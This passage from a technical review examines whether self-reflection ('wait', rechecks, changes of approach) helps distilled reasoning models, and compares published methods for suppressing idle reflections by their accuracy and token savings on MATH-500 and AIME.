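| GPT-4o | 2.51% | 65.8% | 33.8% |
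| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.96% | 54.3% | 20.4% |

(For R1, the paper elsewhere gives a shift rate of at most 0.25%.)

The paper's pooled accuracy figures for the 1.5B model across all tasks, 2.57% with a shift and 16.44% without, are misleading because about 83% of the shifted traces come from Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle that the model almost never solved with or without a shift. On cryptic crosswords, the third task, traces with a shift were more accurate (20.1% against 9.6%), but the difference was no longer detectable when the researchers compared attempts at the same clue.

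Comparing attempts at the same problem is also useful for mathematics, because it removes the effect of problem difficulty, which Hwang and colleagues did not rule out. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro made this comparison, the 1.5B model's gap on MATH-500 shrank from 18 points to about 8, so problem difficulty explains more than half of it. The remaining 8 points don't show that shifts do harm, because the model may shift in response to an attempt that is already going wrong.

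The mathematics prompt also set a hard limit of 750 tokens, whereas R1-Distill-Qwen-7B normally writes about 4,100 tokens on a MATH-500 problem. The limit left little room to try a second approach, and R1's low score suggests that the limit badly hurt its performance. The rarity of shifts in this study is therefore weak evidence about distilled students. Long and colleagues found that changes of approach were common in those models' traces.

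d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also define a stricter event, the "aha moment". The model must have failed the problem at every earlier stage of training and seldom changed course on it, and its attempts with a shift must now succeed more often than its attempts overall. Only 1.79% of samples qualified.

### Reconsidering when the model is uncertain

A change of course might be more useful when the model is unsure of itself. The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy:

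$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

Here $p_t(v)$ is the probability the model gives token $v$ at position $t$. Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability and rises as probability spreads over more tokens. They averaged entropy over each trace and compared the 20% of traces with the highest average with the rest.

In mathematics, the model's own shifts looked less harmful in uncertain traces than in others, but they did not look helpful. Among uncertain traces, those with a shift were 7.4 points less accurate than those without. Among the other traces, the gap was 22.9 points. When traces for the same problem were compared, shifts had no detectable effect in the uncertain group.

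Forced reconsideration did better. The researchers asked the 1.5B model each question a second time, adding "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6% on MATH-500, by 0.45 points on crosswords, and hardly at all on Rush Hour. In the introduction, the researchers attribute the 8.41-point gain in mathematics to triggering reconsideration under high uncertainty, but it came from reconsidering every answer. They do report larger gains on the most uncertain answers.

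Across 320,000 pairs of answers, the second pass corrected 50,574 wrong answers and spoiled 23,500 right ones, about 23% of each group. Accuracy rose only because two thirds of the first answers were wrong. At the same rates, a model that starts at 90% accuracy would lose 18 percentage points. A stronger model would presumably spoil fewer right answers, but a signal that identifies doubtful answers would still be useful.

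Part of the gain may come from giving the model a fresh attempt rather than from reconsidering. Comparing the second pass with the first can't separate the effect of the cue from the effect of trying again.

### Deciding which reflections to cut

If some reflections don't help the model reach the right answer, removing them shouldn't reduce accuracy. Four research groups have tried this, each with its own rule for deciding which reflections to remove.

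Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, use the probability of the word "wait" to study reflections that merely affirm what a model has already written. A large Qwen model picked out such reflections in the output of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and its labels were right 80.6% of the time on a small hand-labeled set. The distilled model tended to give the first word of these reflections a lower probability than the first word of other reflections, apparently because its probability was split between checking and moving on.

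Their rule therefore blocks "wait" whenever its probability is below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, the student can write the word only where it was at least 90% likely, so the rule is close to a complete ban. It removes the word more reliably than it removes the check, because where a check is strongly called for, the student's other likely openings, such as "Let me double-check", also lead to one.

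Long and colleagues use past experience instead. They start from their collection of about 10,000 labeled rechecks. When a small classifier detects that the model is beginning a new one, a text search finds the 30 most similar cases in the collection. The rule then calculates

$$P_{\text{unnecessary}} = \frac{1}{30}\sum_{j=1}^{30} y_j$$

where $y_j$ is 1 if the earlier recheck found nothing and 0 if it found an error. If the result exceeds 0.8, the program inserts a sentence saying that the result needs no further checking. The wording matters. After a plain "No need to check", the model could simply start the check again.

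Kang and colleagues cut the end of the trace. Their method detects candidate answers and, depending on the question, stops the reasoning once a few plausible ones have appeared. This removes everything after that point, including any change of approach.

Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, score every token by how its log probability $\ell_t$ compares with the rest of the same response:

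$$\text{score}_t = \frac{\ell_t - \bar{\ell}}{\sigma_\ell}$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ is the average log probability in the response and $\sigma_\ell$ is the standard deviation. Suppose the average is −0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.6. A "Wait" with a probability of 98% then scores about 0.5, and one with a probability of 7% scores about −3.9.

In one trace they examined closely, two early "Wait"s scored 0.47 and 0.22, and the first led the model to discover that it had misread something. Two later ones scored −3.87 and −4.13. After the last one, the model reopened a step it had already confirmed, using about 700 tokens. Four words in one trace are too few to show a general pattern, but they are consistent with what Liu and colleagues found about unlikely "wait"s.

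Zeng and colleagues use the scores in further RL, not to block tokens while the model is writing. This training favors stretches of high-scoring tokens and penalizes the rest once a response gets too long.

These results need not conflict with the idea that reflection is most useful when a model is uncertain, because they concern two different kinds of uncertainty. High entropy across a trace suggests uncertainty about the solution, whereas a low probability for "wait" means that the model would probably have written something else at that point.

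### What the cuts cost

The accuracies in this table are averages over different sets of benchmarks, so they are comparable only within a row. Qwen3-8B and DeepScaleR-1.5B are distilled models that also had, or may have had, RL before these experiments.

| Model | What the method removes | Accuracy | Tokens | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | "wait" below 90% probability | 64.9% to 64.2% | 8,238 to 6,694 | −18.7% |
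| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | "wait" below 90% probability | 81.3% to 80.2% | 6,418 to 5,312 | −17.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | "wait" below 90% probability | 88.2% to 87.2% | 5,332 to 4,681 | −12.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | rechecks that experience marks as idle | 66.7% to 65.8% | 8,386 to 7,736 | −7.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | all rechecks | 66.7% to 64.2% | 8,386 to 7,467 | −11.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | rechecks that experience marks as idle | 81.0% to 81.4% | 11,361 to 10,386 | −8.6% |
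| Qwen3-8B | text after a few candidate answers | 84.7% to 81.8% | 15,125 to 11,414 | −24.5% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | low-scoring tokens, through RL | 59.6% to 56.1% | 4,741 to 1,698 | −64.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | low-scoring tokens, through RL | 61.9% to 62.7% | 6,252 to 1,476 | −76.4% |
| QwQ-32B (not distilled) | "wait" below 90% probability | 92.2% to 91.2% | 6,804 to 6,152 | −9.6% |
| QwQ-32B (not distilled) | rechecks that experience marks as idle | 82.9% to 83.5% | 10,293 to 9,379 | −8.9% |

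Liu and colleagues say that their method shortens output without reducing accuracy. For the 7B and 32B students, they base this on results at a threshold of 0.7, where output was 14.3% and 11.1% shorter and accuracy held steady or rose slightly. They chose that threshold after seeing results on the same benchmarks, so these figures make the method look somewhat better than it is.

Long and colleagues saved 20.3% of tokens on MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B by suppressing every recheck. Their experience-driven version saved 16.8% there, so the "up to 20.3%" in their abstract also needs correcting.

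The largest savings are the hardest to interpret. Zeng and colleagues cut off every response at 8,192 tokens, and the original Qwen3-8B averaged 7,737 tokens on AIME problems, so it must often have reached the limit before answering. Long and colleagues let the same model write about 17,000 tokens on AIME 2025 and measured 67.7% accuracy, about twice the 33.3% that Zeng and colleagues report. Training the model to write less therefore lets it finish more often, which can hide any accuracy lost by cutting reflections. DeepScaleR, whose responses were shorter to begin with, lost 3.5 points.

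Zeng and colleagues also cut low-scoring tokens out of finished traces and fine-tuned student models on what was left, but the students did badly. Useful self-corrections can have low scores too, and removing them left steps that no longer followed from the text before them.

### Do the rules pick the right reflections?

A rule that cuts only idle reflections should save most of the tokens that cutting every reflection would save, with a small part of the accuracy loss. Stopping Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer saves 4,524 tokens and lowers accuracy by 3.8 points. The selective rule by Kang and colleagues achieves 82% of that saving but suffers 76% of that loss. On these numbers, it is hardly better than choosing at random which traces to cut short.

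Using past experience to choose which rechecks to suppress works better. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the method by Long and colleagues achieves 71% of the token saving from suppressing all rechecks, with 36% of the accuracy loss. It was also more accurate than full suppression in all 15 comparisons across three models and five benchmarks. Some of that advantage comes from suppressing fewer checks. But for Qwen3-8B and QwQ-32B, average accuracy was slightly higher than with no suppression, which would be hard to explain if the method suppressed checks at random. What a model is checking, such as a routine derivative, seems to help predict whether the check will find an error.

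### Where the losses fall

A small average loss could hide a larger loss on the hardest problems, if those are where reflection corrects mistakes. This table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on two AIME exams and the easier MATH-500. Liu and colleagues did not test their models on AIME 2025.

| Model | What the method removes | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
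| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | "wait" below 90% | −3.4 | | −1.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | "wait" below 90% | −3.7 | | +1.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | "wait" below 90% | −4.1 | | 0.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | rechecks marked as idle | +1.3 | −2.9 | −0.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | all rechecks | −0.8 | −4.0 | −3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | rechecks marked as idle | −1.7 | +2.3 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | all rechecks | −4.0 | −1.0 | −0.6 |

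When Liu and colleagues blocked "wait", all three distilled models lost about four points on AIME and almost nothing on MATH-500. The pattern is suggestive but uncertain. With eight attempts at each of 30 problems, the average AIME loss of 3.7 points is about one and a half standard errors from zero, assuming the attempts are independent. With a threshold of 0.3, the 7B student gained 6.3 points on AIME. In a separate experiment, blocking unlikely "wait"s during RL on the 1.5B student lowered accuracy by 2.6 points on AIME 2024 and 0.6 on MATH-500, compared with the same training without blocking, so the loss was again larger on AIME.

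Suppressing all rechecks in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 3.4 points, or 17 of 500 problems, close to the loss on AIME 2025. But the number of errors rose by more than a third on MATH-500, compared with about 7% on AIME 2025. This agrees with Kang and colleagues' counts for the same model, in which reflection corrected a far larger share of wrong first answers on MATH-500 than on AIME.

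The two patterns may differ because the methods remove different things. "Wait" can introduce a new approach as well as a check, and a student most needs new approaches on hard problems. Long and colleagues suppress only rechecks, which mainly catch the slips that seem typical of easier problems. If so, removing checks lowers accuracy most on problems the student can nearly solve, while removing changes of approach lowers it more on the hardest problems.

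Benchmark averages can't show when reflection helps, because AIME includes some problems that a student always solves and MATH-500 includes some that it never solves. A direct test would first measure how often the unmodified student solves each problem, then show at which success rates suppressing reflection lowers accuracy. It would also have to suppress rechecks and changes of approach separately, on the same problems.
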